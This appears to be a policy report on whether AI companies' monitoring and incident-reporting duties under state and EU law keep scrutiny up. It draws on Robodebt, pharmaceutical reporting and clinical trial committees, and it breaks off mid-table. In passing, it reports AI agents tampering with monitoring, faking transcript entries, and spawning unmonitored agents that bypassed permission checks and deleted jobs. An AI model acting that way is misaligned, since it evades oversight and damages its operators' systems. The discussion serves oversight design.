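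Scrutiny of the scheme initially rose when problems became public. Around the end of 2016, thousands of people complained about debts they didn't recognise. The national Ombudsman began to investigate in January 2017, and soon afterwards the Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme under a contract worth about A$1 million.

PwC wrote a long draft but never delivered a final report, and the department didn't insist on one. A draft is easier to ignore, because nobody has to respond to its recommendations or explain to a minister why they haven't. Officials had a fair idea of what PwC had found but stopped the findings from becoming official, so this isn't quite avoidance in the investor's sense.

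The department treated the courts in a similar way. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling and didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, but an appeal could have settled the question for the whole scheme with a public, binding ruling.

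In August 2018 the Department of Social Services did seek advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful. The department left the advice in draft, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

Some of this was concealment. The royal commission into Robodebt found in its July 2023 report that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. But many of those who ran the scheme hadn't read the 2014 advice, or could tell themselves that later changes had dealt with it, so their failure to ask was avoidance rather than concealment. They could have corrected this by getting a legal opinion, which costs very little next to A$1.76 billion. When the government finally asked the Solicitor-General for one in 2019, it stopped relying on averages alone within about two months of receiving his answer.

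## Do reporting duties keep scrutiny up?

Only a few of the reporting duties that apply to AI companies keep scrutiny up. Most start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. Reports due on fixed dates are harder to avoid, but the American ones mostly concern companies' safety documents and internal use of AI. None of the laws that impose these duties sets a minimum review rate for systems that customers use.

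An event-triggered duty requires a company to report once it has discovered an incident, while a calendar duty requires a report on a fixed date whatever has happened. Suppose two companies run the same faulty chatbot, and only one reads its transcripts. Under an event-triggered duty, the company that reads them has to file a report, while the other can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Under a calendar duty to describe the chatbot's failures every quarter, the company that hasn't been reading its transcripts has to start, admit that it hasn't looked, or lie.

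### The words that start the clock

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

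New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour limit, but uses only the "reasonable belief" wording.

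That wording is stricter than California's. A developer's engineers might read logs in which a model tampers with its own monitoring before their managers have formally concluded anything. In California, the developer could then argue that it hasn't yet discovered an incident. In New York and Illinois, the facts it already has may be enough to start the reporting period. But the developer still has to learn those facts, which it won't do if nobody reads the logs.

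None of the three reporting clauses specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which also matters. In early July, for example, OpenAI's leaders still hadn't heard about the message board that one of its teams had noticed in May. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices, a manufacturer generally counts as aware of a reportable event as soon as any of its employees is. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a company to benefit from poor internal communication.

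Noticing incidents sooner can shorten the regulator's wait more than a tighter reporting deadline does. If a company takes 60 days to notice an incident, the regulator hears of it within 75 days under California's 15-day deadline and within 63 under New York's 3-day deadline. New York's deadline is four fifths shorter, but it reduces the maximum wait by only 16%. If the company noticed the incident in 30 days, the regulator would hear within 45 days even under California's deadline. A stricter reporting trigger might also make a nervous company less willing to investigate, much as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

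### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

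Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss. GPT-4o's flattery of its users is unlikely to qualify under any of the four clauses. The attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. It isn't known to have hurt anyone or done damage on that scale, so it would have to count as deception. METR's discovery that some agents had faked entries in their transcripts somewhat supports that argument. Anthropic's break-ins fit less well, since Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation.

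Even a developer that monitors diligently may therefore go years without having to report anything to the state. If a large developer fails to file a required report, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The fines also penalize a company only for not reporting an incident it knows about, not for failing to find one.

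The public can't yet tell how many reports the California law has produced. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page about the law, links to a portal for confidential reports but gives no count of them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

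These totals will be as ambiguous as any other incident count unless the state also publishes how much each developer reviewed, which the law doesn't require developers to report.

The portal also accepts reports from the public, so a user who has suffered harm can write to the state directly, even if the company is unwilling to look for problems. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

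### Reports that fall due anyway

SB 53 does require a report on a fixed schedule. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. New York and Illinois have copied this duty.

The word "any" weakens the reporting duty, because a developer that has made no assessment arguably has nothing to summarise. The same law does stop developers from neglecting assessments altogether, by requiring them to publish and comply with a framework describing how they assess and manage the risks of internal use. But each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides how often it has to assess those risks.

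Developers also have some say over when they report. California lets a developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the change. The New York version is safer, because a developer that expected problems in the spring might otherwise delay its report until autumn.

The bigger limitation is that these summaries cover only what happens when a developer uses its models inside the company. The events of July 2026 showed that this is worth knowing, but a developer could file a careful summary every quarter without having read a single conversation between its chatbot and a customer.

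The state laws require another report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The developer releases the model itself, so it can't overlook the event that triggers this duty and has no reason to remain ignorant of it. But the duty applies on the day of release, before most customers have used the model.

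### The audit in Illinois

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, with the audit requirement starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

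The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material failure to comply. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors who want to be hired again may be reluctant to find many problems.

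The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers the safety framework, the release reports and the quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit is narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no amendments in the second chamber, so the quoted wording probably survived into the final act.

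In practice the auditor may reach incidents another way, because the developer's framework has to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer has to follow that framework. If a developer has promised to review 5% of conversations every week, an auditor can find out that it reviewed only 1% in March, but a promise of "appropriate monitoring" gives the auditor little to test. Five of the eleven frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues read were similarly vague.

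The audit also gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege in their audits. The audits would be less useful if developers used privilege to withhold monitoring records from the auditor.

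### Europe's duty to monitor

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to look for problems. Article 72 requires providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to run a post-market monitoring system. The Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this monitoring system as all the provider's activities to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems". The provider must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the AI system's life, following a written plan.

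A provider that stored every conversation and read none would break Article 72 of the EU AI Act, even if no incident came to light. The article requires monitoring in proportion to the risks, but it doesn't specify how much to read, and the provider writes the monitoring plan. A plan could let the review rate fall when complaints rise without obviously breaking the article, unless a regulator read it closely enough to object.

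Article 73 requires a report only when a serious incident occurs. Providers must notify national authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity (Jones Walker, 2025). The general limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of the article's aims. The reports can help authorities spot a danger that several companies have each met once, but they can't reveal one that no company has noticed.

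The European definition of a serious incident is much wider than the American one. It covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. If a high-risk system contributed to one patient's serious injury, the provider would have to report it. In California, the same injury would count only if somebody had gained unauthorised access to the model's weights or the developer had lost control of the model.

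These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU gave companies more time by postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, applies the same dates to incident reporting.

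*Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, instead lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The later date, August 2028, is the safer guide to what companies will do. Latvijas Banka says that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk also start then, and a monitoring duty has little force before anyone has to decide which systems it covers.

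Separate duties already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for initial reports. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

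These deadlines are also event-triggered, since they run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. But after the first report, the developer has to follow a schedule, sending an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. That makes it harder for a company to disclose a fault and then lose interest. The code also gives signatories a modest duty to look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and incident databases.

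According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports. The same office would then see a developer's reports about both its model and its chatbot, and could ask the developer to explain any mismatch.

### What would a company owe if it never looked?

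One way to sort these duties is to imagine a large developer that releases a model and then never examines how customers use it.

| Duty | What makes it fall due | What the developer that never looks would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, California | Discovering an incident | Nothing, unless somebody else pointed out the incident |
| Incident report, New York and Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Nothing, unless somebody else supplied the facts |
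| Incident report, EU | Becoming aware of an incident or of the model's part in it | Nothing, unless somebody else made it aware |
| Summary of internal risks, all three states | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A summary of any assessment of internal use, and nothing about customers |
| Release report, all three states | Releasing a new or substantially changed model | Results of assessments made before release |
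| Independent audit, Illinois | Every year from 2028 | A full audit, which would expose the neglect if the developer had promised to monitor |
| Post-market monitoring, EU high-risk systems | Applies continuously, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | It would be breaking the law |

Only the audit and the European monitoring duty would cause this developer much trouble, and neither yet applies to most systems. The incident-reporting duties require a company to disclose what it knows. They would work much better if outsiders regularly told companies about incidents, because a company that has received a detailed complaint can't easily claim it didn't know about the incident.

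Employees can report problems too. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish safety staff who report certain dangers or violations, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who has seen a warning sign can then pass it on even if her manager would rather not hear it, but this helps only if someone inside the company has looked for problems.

### Do companies meet their deadlines?

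AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to know how often companies will be late. Similar rules have applied in medicine for decades. A drug maker has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that isn't on the drug's label. The 15 days start when the company receives the information, so taking longer to reach a conclusion doesn't extend the deadline.

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, examined about 1.6 million of these reports from 2004 to mid-2014. About 10% (160,383) arrived late, and 40,464 of those involved a patient's death. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

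Reports of deaths were therefore the most likely to miss the deadline, as one would expect if companies dislike reporting bad news. Ma and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation, that companies may take longer to verify a death. The rules don't allow extra time for that, but a company that spends three weeks checking a report of a death isn't ignoring it.

Makers of medical devices seem to do worse. They generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates, so they can't be classed as on time or late.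 Among reports with usable dates, about 16% missed the deadline.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late device reports. The pollution monitors that recorded less around alerts were also clustered in a few places. An average over all organisations therefore overstates the problem at a typical one and understates it at the worst. A regulator with limited staff would benefit from finding the few companies responsible, which is easy if every report has a reliable date.

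These studies suggest that most companies report bad news on time once they have it, but they provide much less evidence about whether companies look for it. Both count the delay from the day the manufacturer says it received the information, so a company that left complaints unopened for a month could still appear punctual. Studies of late reports also can't count reports that were never made. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Much of that gap arises because doctors and patients don't report reactions, so companies may never have heard of those cases.

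Besides urgent reports, the FDA requires drug companies to file routine safety reports every quarter for the first three years after it approves a drug and every year after that. Companies must file these even if nobody has reported a serious side effect. They must also review safety information from many sources, including the scientific literature, instead of waiting for complaints. The state AI laws have borrowed the urgent reports from this system but have no close equivalent of the routine ones for products in use.

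### When everybody knows the schedule

A duty to report on a set schedule has its own weakness, because a company that knows when somebody will look can prepare for it. Many American monitors for particle pollution run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes in advance, so a factory or a city can find out which days will be measured.

Ground monitors that run one day in six can't show what happens on the other five, so Zou used satellites, which estimate the amount of particles in the air from how the particles scatter and absorb light. In areas with these monitors, the air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

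Weekly routines can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle shifts through the week, so over time the monitors run equally often on Mondays and Sundays. Weather wouldn't explain it either, because it doesn't depend on the government's monitoring schedule. The most plausible explanation is that someone cut pollution on days when it would be measured.

The average gap would make the monitors' readings understate average pollution by little more than 1%, but Zou found that the gap was larger in periods of high pollution, when a city had more reason to fear breaking the federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, asking residents and businesses to pollute less, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the clean-up.

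Unlike the monitors that took fewer readings around pollution alerts, monitors on the one-day-in-six schedule took theirs as planned, but the air itself changed. A rule that guarantees scrutiny on fixed days can therefore produce accurate readings that don't represent other days.

An AI company could respond to an announced audit more easily than a city can. If an auditor planned to examine a chatbot's conversations in the first week of each quarter, the company could tighten the chatbot's filters that week, postpone a risky update until the week after, and bring in extra reviewers. It could do this without closing a factory, and could reverse the changes the following Monday.

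But conversations, unlike yesterday's air, leave records. An auditor who arrives on a known date can ask for logs from weeks that the company couldn't have predicted, provided it has kept them all. The Illinois audit could work like this, since everyone will know that it happens once a year, but the auditor is entitled to whatever past material it reasonably needs. An audit that could cover any week of the year would be much harder to game than one that covered only the week of the visit, though a company could still decide to record less.

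### How often is often enough?

NIST's paper by Rao and colleagues leaves open how often an organisation should monitor a deployed system. This is understandable, since no single interval would suit both a hospital's sepsis model and a shop's chatbot. As a result, neither a company nor a regulator can cite a federal standard to show whether the company monitors often enough.

The main considerations are easy to write down. Suppose that each review costs *c* and finds every fault present, that new faults appear at a rate of *f* per day, and that each does harm worth *h* per day until a review finds it. If the company reviews every *T* days, a fault lasts for *T*/2 days on average before the company finds it. The total cost per day is

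*c*/*T* + *fhT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*fh*).

If a review costs £1,000, a fault appears every 100 days on average, and each fault does £500 of harm a day, the best interval between reviews is 20 days. Reviews and harm together then cost £100 a day. Reviewing every 90 days would save £39 a day on reviews but raise the total to about £236 a day, because faults would last longer.

The best interval also depends on how likely faults are. If they became four times as common, the company should review every ten days instead of every 20. A fixed quarterly schedule can't adjust in this way. It can stop the review rate from falling to zero, but a company that does no more than the schedule requires will still look too rarely when trouble is likely. (The harm *h* here includes harm to users. A company that counts only its own losses will choose a longer interval.)

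Research on financial reports gives some reason to be careful about reporting more often, which is different from looking more often. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual reports to half-yearly and then quarterly ones. Companies that started to report more often cut their investment substantially compared with those that didn't change. They think managers became more concerned with short-term results, which would discourage investments such as a new factory that costs money this quarter and may not pay off for years.

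Evidence from Europe is mixed. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and colleagues, 2017) found that managers in the EU manipulated their companies' real activities more after quarterly reporting became compulsory. Such manipulation includes cutting useful spending to improve the current figures. But in Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no material effect on investment. Few British companies stopped issuing the reports as soon as they were free to, so most can't have thought them very harmful.

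The same problem could arise with AI. If a company had to publish its chatbot's failure rate every month, its engineers might make quick fixes that lowered next month's figure and put off a redesign that would make the chatbot safer in a year. They might also define failures more narrowly. However, the financial studies concern reports to investors, who can sell their shares after a bad quarter. A confidential summary for a regulator puts less pressure on managers, and none of these studies examined safety reporting.

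It is more certain that reporting takes up staff time. An engineer who has to write a report within 72 hours of an incident has less time to investigate it, and a company that operates in three states and the EU may have to write several reports. New York's law allows the state to accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, and California and Illinois have similar provisions, but these will reduce the duplication only once such a standard exists.

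A law can avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to review conversations more often than they report on them. It could require a company to review a fixed share of its conversations every week, keep a dated record of what it reviewed, and send the regulator one summary a year. Managers would then be judged by the public or officials only once a year, but any week without a review would still show up in the record.

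## Can monitoring be fixed in advance so that it does not lapse?

A company can decide in advance how much it will monitor and when, which protects well against monitoring less when it expects bad news. Medical researchers have relied on such plans for decades. But an AI company usually writes its own plan and can rewrite it, which weakens the protection. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both relaxed promises about how often they would test their models, though there is little sign that they did so to avoid bad results.

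Precommitted monitoring is monitoring whose amount, timing and consequences a company fixes before it knows the results. An investor who decides each evening whether to log in to her account can base her decision on that evening's news, but a rule that she must log in every Friday removes that choice.

### What to settle beforehand

A hospital whose chatbot answers patients' questions, for example, has to settle five things in its monitoring plan. If it leaves any of them open, staff can use that to monitor the chatbot less.

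| What the hospital settles | Its rule | The risk if it left this open |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | 300 conversations a week, which a computer picks at random | Staff could pick conversations that look harmless |
| The schedule | Reviewers finish each week's sample by the following Friday | They could put off a bad week until the complaints died down |
| The threshold for escalation | One case of serious harm, or eight ordinary faults in a week, goes to the medical director that day | Every bad week could pass as an exception |
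| The readers | Two nurses from a department that doesn't run the chatbot | The chatbot's manager could explain the faults away |
| A missed check | The chatbot takes no new questions until the reviewers catch up | Missing a check would cost nothing |

The threshold of eight assumes that the hospital tolerates ordinary faults, such as a wrong opening time, in 1% of conversations. A weekly sample of 300 would then contain three on average, and often four or five by chance, but eight or more only about once in a year and a half. If the true rate rose to 3%, a week's sample would reach eight about two times in three. A threshold of five would catch the change sooner, but it would also raise a false alarm roughly every five weeks, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

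The rule for a missed check does the most to prevent lapses, because it applies even when nobody acts. Without it, a manager who dreads the results can avoid them by skipping that week's check.

### How many conversations are enough?

If a fault appears in a share *f* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Conversations reviewed in a week | Chance of seeing a fault present in 1% | Chance of seeing a fault present in 0.1% |
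|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The hospital's usual sample of 300 will almost certainly reveal the more common fault within a week, but will probably miss the rarer one. If a rule raises the sample to 3,000 after any warning, the hospital has a 95% chance of finding the rarer fault. If the hospital instead cuts its sample to 30 after a warning, it has only a 26% chance of finding even the more common fault.

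If the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a week, the rarer fault affects 20 of them. A hospital that reviews 300 conversations a week needs ten weeks for a 95% chance of seeing that fault, by which time it has affected 200 conversations. If the hospital reviews 3,000 a week, it needs one week. The hospital that cut its weekly sample to 30 would need ten weeks for the same chance of seeing the more common fault, which by then would have affected 2,000 conversations.

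At two minutes each, reviewing 300 conversations in a normal week takes ten hours, and reviewing 3,000 in a week with a warning takes 100. If warnings come in one week out of ten, the average is a manageable 19 hours a week, but the hospital has to arrange spare reviewers or an automated first pass before it needs them. It also has to define in advance what counts as a warning, such as a rise in complaints to 50% above the average of the previous eight weeks, or news that the same model has failed at another hospital. If it chose the definition after seeing the complaints, it could always set the threshold just above them.

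These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they notice only half, the chance of catching the more common fault in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 78%. The hospital could find out how many faults its reviewers miss by planting known ones in the sample.

### Does a plan make people check?

Experiments on individuals suggest that fixing monitoring in advance can keep it from lapsing, though a plan without consequences can have a very small effect. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined 138 experiments on nearly 20,000 people. Each compared people whom researchers had encouraged to track their progress towards a goal, such as losing weight, with people they hadn't. The average person in the encouraged group checked their progress more often than about 98% of the comparison group (a standardised difference of 1.98).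 The effect on reaching the goal was much smaller (0.40), with the average encouraged person doing better than about 66% of the comparison group.

Tracking helped people more when they physically recorded the results, and when they reported them to someone or made them public. That supports keeping a dated log and having someone else read it. But the 98% figure probably overstates how well monitoring plans would work. Many of the experiments told volunteers to keep a record and counted whether they did, and an employee with a product to defend has stronger reasons than a volunteer not to keep one.

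Medical screening is a closer parallel to monitoring, because both can bring bad news. Milkman and colleagues (2013), in *Planning prompts as a means of increasing preventive screening rates*, sent reminders to 11,918 American employees who were overdue for a colonoscopy, an examination for bowel cancer. Half of the reminders carried a sticky note with space to write down the appointment. Of the people who got the note, 7.2% had the examination, compared with 6.2% of the others. The gain was worthwhile for the price of a sticky note, but about 93% of the people who got one still didn't go. They faced no penalty for leaving the note blank or ignoring the date they had written.

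### Committees that watch clinical trials

Clinical trials combine a plan with people assigned to carry it out. A drug company that monitored its own trial would be tempted to stop when the drug looked good and continue when it looked bad. The Greenberg Report, written in 1967 by advisers to the US National Heart Institute, recommended that an outside group review the results of large trials as they came in. Such groups, called data monitoring committees, are now standard in large trials of treatments for serious diseases.

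Before the results start to arrive, a charter names the members of a drug trial's monitoring committee, mostly doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The charter also sets when they will meet, often after a certain number of deaths or heart attacks, and how extreme a result has to be before they consider stopping the trial. A separate statistician prepares the interim results. The committee sees which group of patients is doing better, but the sponsor and the trial's own doctors normally don't. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides.

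The limits have to be strict because each look at the results is another chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing and the committee tests the results five times, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the overall risk is about 14%. One common plan, which O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979, keeps the total at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. At the first of five looks, a difference must be so large that chance would produce it in about one in 200,000 trials of a useless drug, compared with one in 25 at the last look.

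The committees have stopped some very harmful treatments. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this saved lives. In April 1989 the committee overseeing the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two of these drugs. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative ended its trial of combined hormone therapy after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancers had crossed the preset limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

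Nobody has assigned some trials a committee and others none, so it is hard to say from these cases how much harm the committees prevent overall. The committees have also failed. In late 1999 the committee for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw more deaths and heart problems in one group than in the other, and let the trial run to its end. Merck, which made Vioxx, withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, later objected that the trial was designed to stop counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx fell into that gap. A company can follow a fixed rule exactly and still get a misleading answer if the rule is a bad one.

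Stopping a trial early also exaggerates its results, since a lucky run is more likely to cross the limit for stopping. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that didn't. If a drug reduced deaths from 10% to 8% in the full trials, it would typically have appeared to reduce them to about 5.7% in a trial that stopped early. A hospital that ended its extra reviews at the first good week would overestimate its chatbot in the same way. It should commit beforehand to, say, four weeks of larger samples after a warning, whatever the samples show.

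An AI company could set up a similar committee fairly easily, with a charter and weekly results that arrive whether or not the product team wants to discuss them. The committee's job would be harder than in medicine, though, partly because bad advice is harder to count than deaths. A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, and the trial has a placebo group for comparison, while a company may update its chatbot every month and seldom keeps a comparison group for long.

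### When a reading is missing

A monitoring plan needs a rule for gaps in the data, because even a diligent company will sometimes miss a week. American regulators leave missing days out of their air pollution calculations, which amounts to assuming that those days were like the others. Mu and colleagues propose filling the gaps with realistic estimates, so that an agency gains less by switching off a monitor.

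They tested two ways to fill gaps in fine-particle readings. One averages readings from monitors within 20 miles, giving the nearest the most weight. It explained 81.4% of the variation in readings that the monitors did take, but it could fill only 38.6% of the gaps, because many monitors had no other working monitor within that distance. The other uses a more complicated computer model that draws on satellite data and can fill every gap.

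If a review of a chatbot is missed, the best replacement is for an auditor to read the stored conversations later. If nobody kept them, the regulator has to choose a fault count for the missed review. Suppose the hospital reviews ten weeks of a 13-week quarter and finds 33 faults, including six in the worst of those weeks. It skips the other three weeks, when it would have found 12 faults a week.

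| What the regulator does about the three missing weeks | Average faults per week |
|---|---|
| Reads the stored conversations | 5.3 |
| Ignores the missing weeks | 3.3 |
| Uses the average of the other ten weeks | 3.3 |
| Uses the worst of the other ten weeks | 3.9 |
| Uses a fixed penalty figure of 15 | 6.0 |

Even substituting the worst recorded week for each missing one is too lenient here, because the hospital skipped every week that was really bad. A replacement figure removes the benefit of skipping only if it is at least as bad as the reading the hospital expects. But such a penalty figure is harsh on a hospital whose server broke down in a quiet week. The fairest rule is probably to read the stored conversations when they exist and use the penalty figure only when they don't, which also gives the hospital a good reason to keep its logs.

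A lapse in monitoring can't be fixed until somebody notices it. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so from the outside it looks the same as a working filter that has found nothing. To tell them apart, a company can send a daily test message through every channel that is harmless but should trigger the filter, and treat the absence of an alarm as a fault.

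Another monitoring gap at Anthropic was discovered only because an AI agent caused damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how an agent working inside the company started further agents that bypassed the usual permission checks and that no monitor covered. One of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

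### Outsiders who want the next contract

Outside monitors don't share the company's reluctance to look for problems, but using them works only while they stay independent. China's air pollution monitoring shows how a well-designed system can go wrong. In 2016 the central government took nearly 1,500 monitoring stations away from local officials, who had been known to spray water near the sensors, and gave them to six private firms. It paid the firms' costs itself and spread each firm's stations over several provinces so that none would grow close to local officials.

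The reform didn't stop local governments from buying other things from the firms that monitored them. Fisman and colleagues found that the chance of a city giving a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, the pollution reported by the stations fell, but satellite readings didn't change. Satellites are less precise and could have missed a small improvement, but other evidence points to collusion. The contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which depended partly on clean air. Cities also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, which is hard to explain if enforcement was improving the air.

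Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities that gave out such contracts. The central government could have banned the monitors from selling anything else to the cities they monitored. The researchers speculate that it did not do so because fewer firms would then have bid.

AI companies face the same difficulty because few organisations know enough to check them, and those few often want access or other work from them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that organisations reviewing its risk reports may not have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't be teams whose revenue and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Because of the word "entirely", a reviewer that earned a third of its income from other work for Anthropic might still qualify, depending on how one reads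 "financial interest". China's experience suggests banning reviewers outright from doing other work for the companies they review, and keeping some measurement that the reviewer doesn't control.

Outsiders also need access to evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A company that agreed to these terms before an incident couldn't negotiate weaker ones afterwards, when it would know what the researchers were likely to find.

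### What the developers promised

In their published frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say when they will reassess the most serious risks from their models. The table compares the current versions: Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Regular interval | What triggers an extra assessment | Room for manoeuvre |
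|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Anthropic judges what is significant |
| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for a model's safety no longer holds | No update if the model hasn't materially changed, if it seems similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month |
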